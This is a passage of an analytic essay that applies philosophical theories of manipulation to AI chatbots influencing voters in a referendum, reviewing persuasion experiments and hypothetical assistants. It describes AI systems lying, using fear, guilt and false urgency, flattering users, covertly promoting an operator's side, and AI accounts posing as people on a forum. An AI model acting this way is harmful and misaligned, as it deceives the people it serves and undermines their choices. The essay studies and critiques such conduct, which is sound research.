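Shortcuts often serve people well. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, argues that simple rules based on experience can lead to better decisions under uncertainty than complex analysis. If the assistant tells a voter that a union she trusts supports the measure, it influences her through a heuristic but also gives her useful information. The third condition in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition should exclude this case, since it covers only influence that is likely to make decision-making worse. But to apply that condition, we have to know what good decision-making is.

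Some biases can be identified without knowing which choice is right. "Ninety percent survive" and "ten percent die" describe the same fact, so if a patient's choice about an operation depends on which one she hears, her reasoning has probably gone wrong, unless she takes the wording as a hint about what the surgeon recommends. Researchers can detect this kind of error by varying the wording at random, and they can do the same with descriptions of a ballot measure. Framing effects are the most promising case for the exploitation account because researchers don't need to know how anyone ought to vote.

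Other biases need a more controversial standard. Suppose a voter opposes the measure because it would replace her village clinic with a better one ten miles away that would serve more people. An economist might diagnose loss aversion. She might reply that people have built their lives around the clinic, and that taking it away is worse than failing to provide a new one. To call her biased, the economist has to say how much a loss should count compared with a gain, which may be one of the things the referendum is about. Expected utility theory wouldn't settle this, because it defines the rational choice as the one with the highest probability-weighted value but leaves open how much she should value the clinic in the first place. Appeals to rationality can also backfire. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a study by Li and Hsee in which advice to "be rational" could steer people away from the choices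 that were best for them, and they note that laypeople often take rationality to mean leaving emotions out.

Defining manipulation as the exploitation of biases also carries a political danger. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call certain marketing practices manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suggests that they do so because the resulting choices look too irrational to them to have any other explanation. If so, a theory meant to protect people's autonomy becomes a reason to dismiss their choices, especially when they don't belong to an elite. The losing side in a referendum could easily argue in the same way that because the voters chose badly, someone must have exploited their biases.

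### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues try to avoid disputes about results by separating two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what people believe or do after an AI system has persuaded them. Process harm is damage to their decision-making, whatever they decide. If a chatbot persuades people to count calories, the outcome may be good for one user and dangerous for another who is underweight. On their view, rational persuasion can lead to a bad outcome but involves no process harm, whereas manipulation always involves some.

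They concentrate on process harm, partly because people agree more about it than about outcomes and partly because developers can act on it sooner. The approach is attractive for a referendum, since the two camps disagree about which outcome would be harmful. It moves the argument away from who should win, though it still needs a standard of good reasoning.

They then group the mechanisms by which AI systems persuade and rank the groups by their risk of process harm. The highest-risk groups are deception and what they call manipulative strategies, which include fearmongering, guilt and gaslighting. Building rapport, seeming human and altering the way choices are presented rank in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest. They offer the list as a starting point and concede that the ranking "is not an exact science".

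### Google DeepMind's experiment

In March 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's findings on how people could misuse AI for harmful manipulation. The company's researchers took eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' list and tested how often an AI model produced them (its *propensity*) and how much people changed after talking to it (its *efficacy*). The nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

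The public policy studies, with 3,603 participants, come closest to the referendum. Each person rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. The topics included ending federal funding for American public broadcasters and withdrawing a tax break from private schools in Britain. The researchers asked participants to learn more about the policy, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

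- a conversation with a model that had instructions to push them in a particular direction and to use manipulative cues
- a conversation with the same model, which had the same covert goal but no instruction to use the cues
- six cards that argued for one side, which the researchers presented as summaries of opinions found through a Google search

A second AI model then judged whether each reply contained any of the eight cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, "othering" (turning people against an out-group), making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

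The researchers counted a view as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Someone who began on the opposite side had to cross the midpoint to count as having switched. Participants could also sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented. The percentages for these outcomes can be calculated from their published counts.

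| Public policy studies | Told to use cues | Given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | not applicable |
| Strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated to the promoted side | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both versions of the model beat the cards on every outcome except donations, where the differences were too small to be sure of. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other on any of the four outcomes, although one produced cues more than three times as often. Participants rated the model instructed to manipulate as only slightly less balanced than the other, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

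So a system's propensity seems to be a poor guide to its efficacy, but the result doesn't prove that the cues had no effect. For switching sides, the counts are compatible with anything from a 10-point advantage for the model told to use cues to a disadvantage of about 3 points. Also, seven in ten of that model's replies contained no cue, so the experiment compared moderate use of cues with light use.

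The comparison with the cards is even harder to interpret. In the goal-only condition, more than nine in ten replies contained no cue, yet the conversations still moved more people than the cards did. Perhaps the model gave better arguments, or people learned more when they could ask questions. The researchers describe the gap as "manipulative efficacy", but some of those who changed their minds may have heard a good reason to. No group talked to a model that argued for a policy without using any of the cues. To measure what the cues contribute, researchers would need to delete them from half of the conversations and keep the arguments.

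The results for individual cues don't fill this gap because they are only correlations. Some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. But a model might appeal to guilt mainly when a participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it had some effect. Some cues may also put people off.

The instruction to manipulate made more difference outside politics. In the health studies, people chose between two fictitious supplements. Of those who began with the other preference, 55 percent switched when the model was told to use cues, compared with 41 percent when it was given only the goal. Forty-six percent switched after reading the cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups. In the finance studies, the instructed model strengthened people's existing preference between two investment funds more often, 49 percent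 of the time compared with 42 percent. The cues may explain these differences, but the researchers scored cues only in the policy conversations, so the results can't confirm this. Outcomes also varied by country. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from one electorate may not hold for another.

### How far to trust the judge

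The figures of 30.3 and 8.8 percent depend on the AI judge. On a set of clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge's accuracy was 94.8 percent, its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 92.8 percent, and its recall (the share of real cues that it flagged) was 93.8 percent.

The judge did much worse on a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version had flagged and including many borderline cases. Against human labels, its accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and its precision to 69.9 percent. The human labels were themselves an uncertain standard. When experts reviewed a small sample, their agreement with the AI judge was 0.15 and their agreement with laypeople was −0.046, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that experts agreed more with the AI than with laypeople,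 but 0.15 is very low. People may not share a clear enough idea of the cues for any judge to label borderline replies correctly.

Even the small error rate on clear examples matters when cues are rare. Write *p* for the true share of replies that contain a cue. The judge flags most of those, and it also wrongly flags some of the others:

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

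Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of clean replies that the judge correctly leaves alone. Rearranging gives

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The researchers report a sensitivity of 0.938. They don't report specificity, but if their three figures describe the same set of examples, they fit together only if specificity was about 0.954. For the model that had only a goal, the estimate is then

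*p* = (0.088 + 0.954 − 1) / (0.938 + 0.954 − 1) = 0.042 / 0.892 ≈ 4.7%

About half of the flags in that condition would be false alarms. The same correction lowers the rate in the other condition only from 30.3 percent to about 29 percent. The instructed model would then have used cues about six times as often as the other, not three and a half times, which makes the similarity of their effects more surprising.

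The correction is uncertain because the judge's error rates may differ between real conversations and the test examples. In simulated conversations where the model's task was to help a user decide, the judge flagged 1.9 percent of replies, so its false alarm rate there can't have been higher than that. If the false alarm rate was 1.9 percent in the goal-only condition too, the estimate for that condition rises to 7.5 percent. But replies that argue for a side are probably harder to classify than neutral help, and if the judge wrongly flagged 8.8 percent of clean replies, the true rate could be zero. Anyone who wants to accuse a particular assistant based on a low cue rate should first measure the judge's errors on that assistant's replies.

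### What a list of cues can miss

Some of the difficulty comes from the definitions. A judge can recognise urgency from the words "registration closes tonight", but it has to know the deadline to say whether the urgency is false. Under the study's definitions, an appeal to fear exaggerates or invents a danger, and scapegoating blames a group *unfairly*. In a referendum campaign, people often disagree about how large the danger is and whether the blame is fair. Another cue, making people doubt the information around them, includes questioning what the news media report. An assistant that correctly tells a user a viral news story is false would show this cue, even though it has helped the user.

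The eight cues also omit anchoring and cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues include among their mechanisms, so the study hardly tests the biases that feature in the debate about nudges. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) also defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in judgment, but its list of 17 tactics includes flattery and appeals to authority. A conversation full of compliments could therefore count as manipulative by that list but not by DeepMind's.

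Smith and colleagues' experiment suggests that we can also test for exploitation by warning people and seeing whether the influence weakens. In the experiment, 488 participants asked for advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface named the tactics in the model's replies, explained how these might work on the user, and pointed out the hidden incentives. Those participants' beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no warnings. We would expect this if the tactics had been exploiting a weakness that people can guard against once they know about it. However, the warnings also revealed that the adviser had an ulterior motive, which would lead a sensible person to discount even its good arguments. Further experiments could help separate these explanations by showing people only the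 names of the tactics, or by attaching the same warnings to honest advice.

### Applying it to the six assistants

The verdicts on the referendum example depend on which version of the account we use.

| Version | Rudinow's definition | El-Sayed and colleagues' definition | The eight cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: balanced evidence | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | None |
| B: one-sided facts | Only if the selection is deceptive | Manipulative if it degrades decisions | Probably none |
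| C: false claims | Manipulative, if the falsehoods are deliberate | Manipulative | Only some falsehoods |
| D: fear, guilt, false urgency | Manipulative, if aimed at a supposed weakness | Manipulative | Several |
| E: undisclosed promotion | Only if hiding the instruction is deceptive | Unclear | Probably none |
| F: unintended lean | Not manipulative without an attempt | Depends on how it leans | Depends on how it leans |

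This account works best for version D. Under the bypassing account, one could condemn version D only after deciding which emotions count as rational. People can still disagree about whether the fear is excessive, but guilt and false urgency are easier to identify, and an investigator could find them by reading the replies.

Version C counts as manipulative under both definitions, but only because each has a separate clause for deception or misrepresentation. The cue list is less reliable here, because a judge using it would flag an invented danger or a false promise but not a calm misstatement of the measure's cost.

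With version B, the eight cues can miss manipulation that fits the definition behind them. El-Sayed and colleagues count cherry-picking as a mechanism that can manipulate, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. An assistant could cherry-pick throughout the campaign and have a cue rate of zero. An investigator would need a list of the relevant facts on both sides to see what it had left out.

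Version E gives accurate arguments to people who didn't ask for them. It might exploit the trust users developed while getting help with other things, but trusting an assistant that has been reliable is a reasonable shortcut, and the arguments are sound. The problem seems to be that an operator is paying for them or ordering them in secret, which doesn't depend on anyone's biases.

In version F, training rewarded replies that users liked, so the assistant may have learned to flatter people or agree with them while favouring the measure. El-Sayed and colleagues list both habits as ways of building trust that can serve manipulation, and their definition doesn't require anyone to have intended them. If this bias affects only which facts the assistant mentions first, an investigator could detect it by randomising the order and measuring how much users' support changes.

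## Manipulation as producing false beliefs and unfitting emotions

A lie about a ballot measure can succeed without bypassing anyone's reason or exploiting a bias. Philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery therefore look at the state of mind that the influence produces. They object to the lie because it creates a false belief, and some also object to influence that creates fear of something harmless or a fixation on something irrelevant. This gives investigators something to measure, because fact-checkers already examine political claims.

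### From deception to faulty mental states

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a two-part test in 1980. As Noggle explains it, an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the person's "putative will", meaning the choice they would have made without it. All six assistants in the referendum example changed some people's choices, so only the deception part can separate version A from version C. Under the putative will part, a woman who already supported the measure and then hears a lie in its favour has not been manipulated. That makes sense if we are counting the votes the lie changed, but less sense if we are judging the assistant, which lied to her as it lied to everyone else.

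Noggle objects that some manipulation involves no deception. The Daisy ad appealed to fear without any obvious deception. The cult leader Jim Jones could exploit people's tendency to follow a crowd without deceiving them about what the crowd was doing.

In 1995, Claudia Mills described a manipulator as someone who offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad but using them because they work. Her account covers true statements used in bad arguments. For example, the measure's author may once have been fined for speeding, but that is no reason to vote against the measure.

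Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, offers a more general theory. It starts from eight cases that look very different, including a swindler who poses as a police officer, a charity that doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries, and an adult who sulks until a friend gives in. Noggle's proposal is that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulators try to move people further away from them:

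- A belief should be true, and people should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to the matter at hand.
- A desire should fit what the person believes they have most reason to do.
- An emotion should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it.

A mental state that falls short of its ideal is faulty. The relevance requirement makes the theory much broader than a ban on lying. The charity manipulates donors by leaving something out, and a speaker can manipulate an audience by burying the important facts under trivial ones. A reasonable emotion can also be faulty if it arises at the wrong moment. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill's employer may be about to lay people off. Her partner Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that she will be too anxious to argue. Jill has good reason to be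 anxious, but her job has nothing to do with the holidays. An assistant could treat voters the same way by mentioning their insecure jobs just before it brings up a measure that won't affect those jobs.

Anne Barnhill accepts most of this but adds that the faulty state must typically, or probably, be against the person's self-interest. On her view, exaggerating a friend's chances so that she applies for a job she would love would not count as manipulation. The condition suits elections less well, because people often vote for what they think is good for others. Suppose a lie persuades a rich man to vote for a tax cut that he had opposed as unfair to the poor. The lie has made him richer, so if self-interest means money, it was not manipulation. Barnhill could answer that false beliefs are *typically* bad for people even if this one wasn't, but then the extra condition excludes very little.

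### Faulty by whose standards?

Mills, and Noggle in 1996, judge manipulation by whether the influencer thinks the belief or emotion is faulty. On this view, someone who passes on a false claim in good faith has not manipulated anyone, just as an honest mistake is not a lie. Noggle considered using objective standards instead, but reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and no formula picks out the relevant facts. He also considered using the standards of the person being influenced, but influencers often don't know those standards, so they couldn't tell whether they were manipulating anybody.

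Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that judging manipulation by the influencer's own standards leads to strange results. In one example, an egotist called Egon sincerely believes that other people's thoughts and feelings are ideal when they serve his interests. Whatever he does to people for his own benefit moves them towards what he regards as their ideal state, so the theory implies that he never manipulates them. The theory can also produce false positives. A racist school principal believes that a student ought to stay uneducated, but gives her useful help out of professional habit. By his own standards he has led her astray, so his help would count as manipulation.

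Jason Hanna prefers objective standards, which avoid both results. Werner objects to these too, because they imply that if two people thought hard about a question and sincerely agreed, one would still have manipulated the other if they were both wrong.

In later work, Noggle suggested using the influencer's standards to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective standards for policy questions, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner worries that this would split the concept in two. But in a referendum we have to ask both whether anybody deserves blame for the 4-point shift and whether the shift reflects what voters want. If voters changed their minds because of a false figure, the shift is a poor guide to what they want, whether or not the speaker believed the figure.

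When the influencer is an AI system, it is also unclear whose standards count as the influencer's. Noggle raises this problem for campaign advertisements, which may be made by dozens of people who disagree about the reasons in them. A chatbot's reply depends on its developer, on the operator who wrote its instructions and on the people who wrote the text it learned from, and the system itself may have no intent. A rough substitute would be to show the chatbot's claims to the same model in a fresh conversation, where it has no side to argue, and ask whether they are true and relevant. If the model rejected claims it had made while campaigning, that would resemble what Mills describes. However, a model that also accepted its falsehoods in the fresh conversation would pass. With objective standards, a fact-checker needs only the text of the replies, but someone still has to decide what is true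 and relevant.

### Can a chatbot with an assigned side persuade honestly?

Keith Dowding's test for emotional appeals is part of his broader description of persuasion that is certainly not manipulative. In such persuasion, persuaders must offer the reasons that convinced them, as well as meet his conditions about genuine emotions and a shared search for truth or agreement.

Researchers could randomly assign a candidate to a chatbot, as Lin and colleagues did, and have it argue using only facts and no emotional appeals. The chatbot would support the candidate because it was instructed to, and would have supported the opponent if instructed differently, so the reasons it gives voters are not why it supports the candidate. It also wouldn't be seeking the truth with the voter, because nothing the voter said could make it change sides.

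A barrister in court or a student in a debating contest would fail Dowding's conditions for the same reasons, but few people would call either a manipulator. Dowding can accept this, because the claim is only that persuasion is honest when it meets the conditions, not that it is manipulative when it doesn't. So the conditions can't show that a chatbot with an assigned side is persuading voters honestly, but it may still not be manipulating them.

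A chatbot that can't change sides could also come closer to Dowding's ideal than some campaigners do, by admitting when a particular claim was wrong. Testers could pose as voters, present a decisive objection to one of its claims, and see whether it withdraws the claim or changes the subject. They could also check whether it repeats the claim to the next voter.

### Pressure without trickery

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail seem manipulative, yet the target usually knows what is going on and need not believe anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her.

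Noggle replies in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts against their own better judgment (akratically). On this view, giving in to the pressure is a mistake, as is adopting a false belief. Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, develops this into the "Mistake Account", in which manipulation is influence that works by getting people to make a mistake.

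Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works through akrasia, and the patient's case gives a reason for doubt. If the patient cares more about the relationship than about avoiding the drug, agreeing to take it is sensible. Noggle could answer that the doctor then didn't manipulate him and only made the consequences of refusing worse. That would keep the theory consistent, but many people would still say that she manipulated him.

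The disagreement matters less for a referendum than for a friendship. An assistant can't see how its users vote, so they can put up with its nagging for weeks and then vote as they like. Pressure might be more effective at getting them to sign a petition or publicly support the measure.

### Counting false claims

The simplest way to measure trickery is to check what share of a chatbot's factual claims are false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, reports three experiments that did this between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, some of whom had more than one conversation. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to large ones such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

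Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 0–100 scale, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the persuasive effect by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

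The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. For a sample of 198 messages, the AI's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. All of those messages came from one older version of GPT-4o, so the sample is weaker evidence that the scores are right for claims made by other models.

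Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The most effective, which told the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political scientists have recommended did worse than the simple prompt: framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points on average, and training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6.

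The number of claims the model made mattered much more. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect among all the experimental conditions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. In one method, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In another, a second model (a *reward model*) predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the reply with the highest predicted effect. Using the reward model increased the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with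 a version of GPT-4o.

The table shows how several changes affected both persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Llama's replies with a reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
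| Telling Llama to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The prompt that asked for facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56 and 70 percent in one experiment and 72 and 82 percent in another.

The more persuasive systems tended to be less accurate, but the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Telling Llama to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, though this is weak evidence because the instruction raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A plausible explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation,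 as the newer GPT-4o did with the facts prompt, runs out of accurate ones.

The reward model is particularly relevant to version F, the assistant with an unintended lean. It selected replies only by how much they were likely to change people's minds, and accuracy fell although nobody had asked for falsehoods. But the fall was small. Fine-tuning also made Llama more accurate without making it less persuasive, so training of this kind doesn't always make a system less truthful.

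To see how far persuasion could go, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average. They contained about 22 claims each, of which nearly 30 percent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. If every claim contributed equally to the shift, the false ones would account for about 4.7 points. If each claim added 0.3 points, they would account for about 2. Both estimates are crude because they assume that false claims persuade people as well as true ones, but on either estimate most of the shift would remain without the false claims.

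The advantage of asking for facts may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the prompt, borrowed from Hackenburg and colleagues, made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

### True statements that mislead

Counting false claims wouldn't detect the omission that misled donors to Noggle's charity. To measure omission, an investigator could ask each campaign to list ten facts that voters should know and have fact-checkers remove any that are false. She could then ask the assistant a general question about the measure and count how many facts from each list it mentions. The assistant looks balanced if it mentions six facts from each list, but not if it mentions nine from one list and only one from the other.

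Equal coverage isn't always fair, because one side may have better facts, and a campaign could fill its list with trivia. To test whether an omission mattered, an investigator could give half of the users the omitted facts after the conversation. If their support for the measure then dropped by 4 points, the assistant had probably gained those points through the omission. If their support stayed the same, the omission had little effect on their views.

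Adding more facts can mislead people too. Noggle describes the political theorist Andrew Sabl's account of politicians who release enormous amounts of information and then supply a biased way to interpret it. An assistant that makes 25 accurate claims in nine minutes could unintentionally have a similar effect. It might cover both lists completely and still leave users with only the impression that the measure had a lot in its favor. Testers could check for this by asking users to name the strongest argument on each side.

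### Values and emotions

Some political disagreements are not about facts. Suppose the measure would tax second homes to pay for rural clinics. A fact-checker can find out how many homes it would affect and how much money it would raise, but not whether it is fair to the owners. A chatbot could argue about fairness for a whole conversation without making a checkable claim. Hackenburg and colleagues had to exclude conversations without claims from their accuracy averages, so a system that always argued this way would have no accuracy score.

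An investigator can partly check whether voters' emotions are fitting. If voters are afraid that their clinic will close, an investigator can ask them how likely they think this is and compare their answers with the health service's published plans. But people who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to feel. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness is appropriate. Paul is clearly being unfair, because Mary couldn't help it. If a council has overspent, however, one camp may think that voters should be furious and the other that they should be mildly disappointed, and this may be a large part of their disagreement. An investigator would have to take a side to say which emotion fits.

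### When one side fails more fact-checks

Even when claims can be fact-checked, the results may favour one party. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. The models may have learned from less accurate material about those candidates, the candidates may have been harder to defend with accurate claims, or the sources used for fact-checking may lean left.

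Judging more of one side's claims to be false is fair if those claims really were false. But that side's supporters will suspect bias, and they will be right to ask for evidence. One precaution would be to send the claims to two panels of fact-checkers, one chosen by each side, and count only the claims that both panels reject. This would guard against a biased verdict, but it would miss more false claims, since either panel could refuse to reject a lie that helps its side.

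### Judging the lies and the slanted facts

Version C, which makes false claims, is manipulative under Goodin's test if the falsehoods are deliberate, at least for the voters who changed their minds because of them. It is harder to judge if the falsehoods are accidental, for example if the assistant overstates the measure's savings because it relied on an out-of-date budget. Under Mills's definition this isn't manipulation, and most people wouldn't call it that if a neighbour made the same mistake. But the voters who believed the figure are as badly informed as if someone had lied to them. Objective standards are therefore better for deciding whether C's 4 points should count as what the public wants. To blame the operator, we would also need to know what the operator knew.

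Some false claims do more harm than others. An assistant that gets a bill's date wrong, for example, does less harm than one that understates its cost by half. An investigator could randomly assign users to groups, correct a different claim for each group, and see which corrections change users' support for the bill.

Version B presents only true facts, all of which favour one side. Whether it deceives people depends on what they think they are getting. A campaign leaflet is also one-sided, but its readers expect that. If a user asks for the best case for the measure, B gives her what she asked for. If she asks what she should know before voting, she will reasonably assume that the answer includes the main drawbacks, and B leaves her with a false belief about the state of the evidence. This is manipulation under Goodin's test if the deception changed her mind, and under Noggle's 1996 theory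 if the omission was deliberate.

Users can't be relied on to notice the slant. In Google DeepMind's public policy studies, people rated a model as fairly balanced when it was covertly promoting one side. B's operator could remove most of the deception by having the assistant say that it is presenting only one side. A similar label would not remove C's deception, because a voter who knows she is hearing one side's case still expects its figures to be true.

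The account judges the parts of version D separately. False urgency gives people a false belief about the deadline, and guilt is unfitting if they have done nothing wrong. Fear is manipulative only if it exceeds the danger or distracts them from something more important. An investigator can check version F's replies for errors and omissions against objective standards without asking why the assistant leans to one side. Version A is not manipulative on this account as long as its evidence is accurate and balanced, which someone would have to verify.

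Version E's arguments are accurate, and users who asked about a recipe have no reason to expect a complete account of the referendum. Any false belief E gives them is about where the argument came from. They may assume that the assistant brought up the measure because it seemed useful to them, when an operator had ordered it to. Fact-checking every claim about the measure would not reveal this.

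## Manipulation as hidden influence or concealed intent

People often confuse two accounts of manipulation that are meant to explain what is wrong with a secret instruction like the one behind version E. On the hidden-influence account, manipulators influence people without their noticing. On the concealed-intent account, people may notice the influence but not its purpose.

### Hiding the influence and hiding its purpose

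The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of the hidden-influence account in 1981. As Noggle sets it out, A manipulates B if four conditions hold:

1. A changes B's tastes, values or choices, or B's reasons for them.
2. A limits or structures B's alternatives, for example by withholding information, to make B more likely to choose as A wishes.
3. B doesn't know about, or doesn't understand, A's effect on these choices.
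4. People would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results.

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

Hardly any voters understand how a chatbot affects their choices, so Ware's third condition does little to separate good assistants from bad ones. The later definition depends instead on how easily a voter could find out about the influence. Suppose a user of version E asks why the assistant mentioned the measure. If the answer discloses the operator's instruction, the influence was not very well hidden. If the answer is that the measure seemed likely to interest her, she has no easy way to learn the truth. Testers could ask an assistant this question hundreds of times and count the honest answers.

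The philosopher Radim Bělohrad defends the concealed-intent account. He holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, offers a version for politics. In this version, manipulators deliberately try to make people want or do something other than what the manipulators think those people already want, and they use methods that "obscure and render deniable" their own intentions. In one of Whitfield's cases, a lobbying organisation makes its marketing look like a utility bill to get people's attention.

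This account handles the case of James and Jacques well, which the bypassing account struggled to do. James was open about his arguments against God's existence but hid his hope that they would lead Jacques to kill himself. The lecturer had no such purpose, which explains why he seems manipulative and she doesn't.

Whitfield's deniability condition also covers manipulators whose purpose people suspect but can't prove. Noggle asks to whom the denial has to be plausible, and how plausible it has to be. These questions are harder to answer for a chatbot, because it words every reply differently and sometimes goes off topic without being instructed to. Version E's operator could dismiss any single remark about the measure as an accident, and the user might well agree. Someone who had read ten thousand of the conversations would find the same denial absurd, so an investigator should judge it against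 all of them.

### Open manipulation and innocent secrets

Both accounts have trouble explaining manipulation that happens in the open. A child who nags for ice cream hides neither the nagging nor the reason for it, and teenagers who press a friend to smoke make it obvious what they want. Most shoppers likewise know why a shop gives away cubes of cheese, yet some still feel they ought to buy a piece.

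Concealment seems to be only one way to manipulate people. Something might still be hidden from the shopper, who may not understand why a free cube of cheese creates a sense of debt. But people seldom understand why a good argument convinces them either, so by that standard nearly all influence would be hidden. Noggle thinks hidden manipulation is probably worse than the open kind, other things being equal, because it is harder to resist. That could be true even if open tactics such as nagging and peer pressure are also manipulative.

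The same problem comes up in campaigns. Everyone who understood the Daisy ad knew that it was meant to turn them against Goldwater, so the ad doesn't count as manipulation under the concealed-intent account, however much unreasonable fear it caused.

Some hidden influence is also innocent. A nurse may speak slowly to calm a frightened patient, who never notices the effect. A woman who plans a surprise party for her husband conceals her intentions from him for weeks. A reporter might write an accurate article about rural clinics while privately hoping that it will help the measure, but it would be odd to say that she had manipulated her readers. Bělohrad could reply that the reporter does intend to inform people, so she isn't projecting a false intention. That seems right, but many persuaders have mixed motives, and the definition doesn't specify how much of a second motive they may conceal.

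Klenk objects that the hidden-influence account shifts the burden of detecting manipulation to its victims. If an influence stops being manipulative once people could easily notice it, a company can clear itself by giving them a way to notice, perhaps just a line in a settings menu. Voters who missed the line would seem to have only themselves to blame. Those who are tired, trusting or unused to computers would be the least protected, though they probably need protection most.

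### What an AI system can hide from a voter

Before an investigator can test for concealment, she has to decide which facts matter. Klenk notes that the hidden fact could be the outcome someone wants, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If the last of these counts, any AI-written text that doesn't declare its origin is manipulative, even a balanced summary of the evidence. A chatbot that talks to voters could hide at least five facts:

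- that it is an AI
- that it has an aim, such as winning support for the measure
- who set the aim
- what personal data it uses
- what technique it uses, such as raising the measure whenever someone mentions money

A system can hide several of these at once. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a discontinued experiment in which 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online forum over four months. The accounts falsely claimed professional authority and personal trauma, and tailored their comments to people's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which they inferred from earlier posts. Users and moderators objected to the secret automation, the false identities and the profiling without consent, but only after the experiment had ended. None of these objections depends on whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

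Personal data can also shape a chatbot's answers when nobody has an intent to conceal. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterms. Each user asked the same election questions four times, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by about 0.1 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale that the researchers' two AI judges used. The lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

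A user could try to detect this lean by switching memory off and asking again, but ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, so no single user could be sure of seeing such a small difference. If the lean affects anyone's views, it is hidden influence without concealed intent. The researchers call their figures preliminary, and they measured ChatGPT's answers, not how those answers affected voters.

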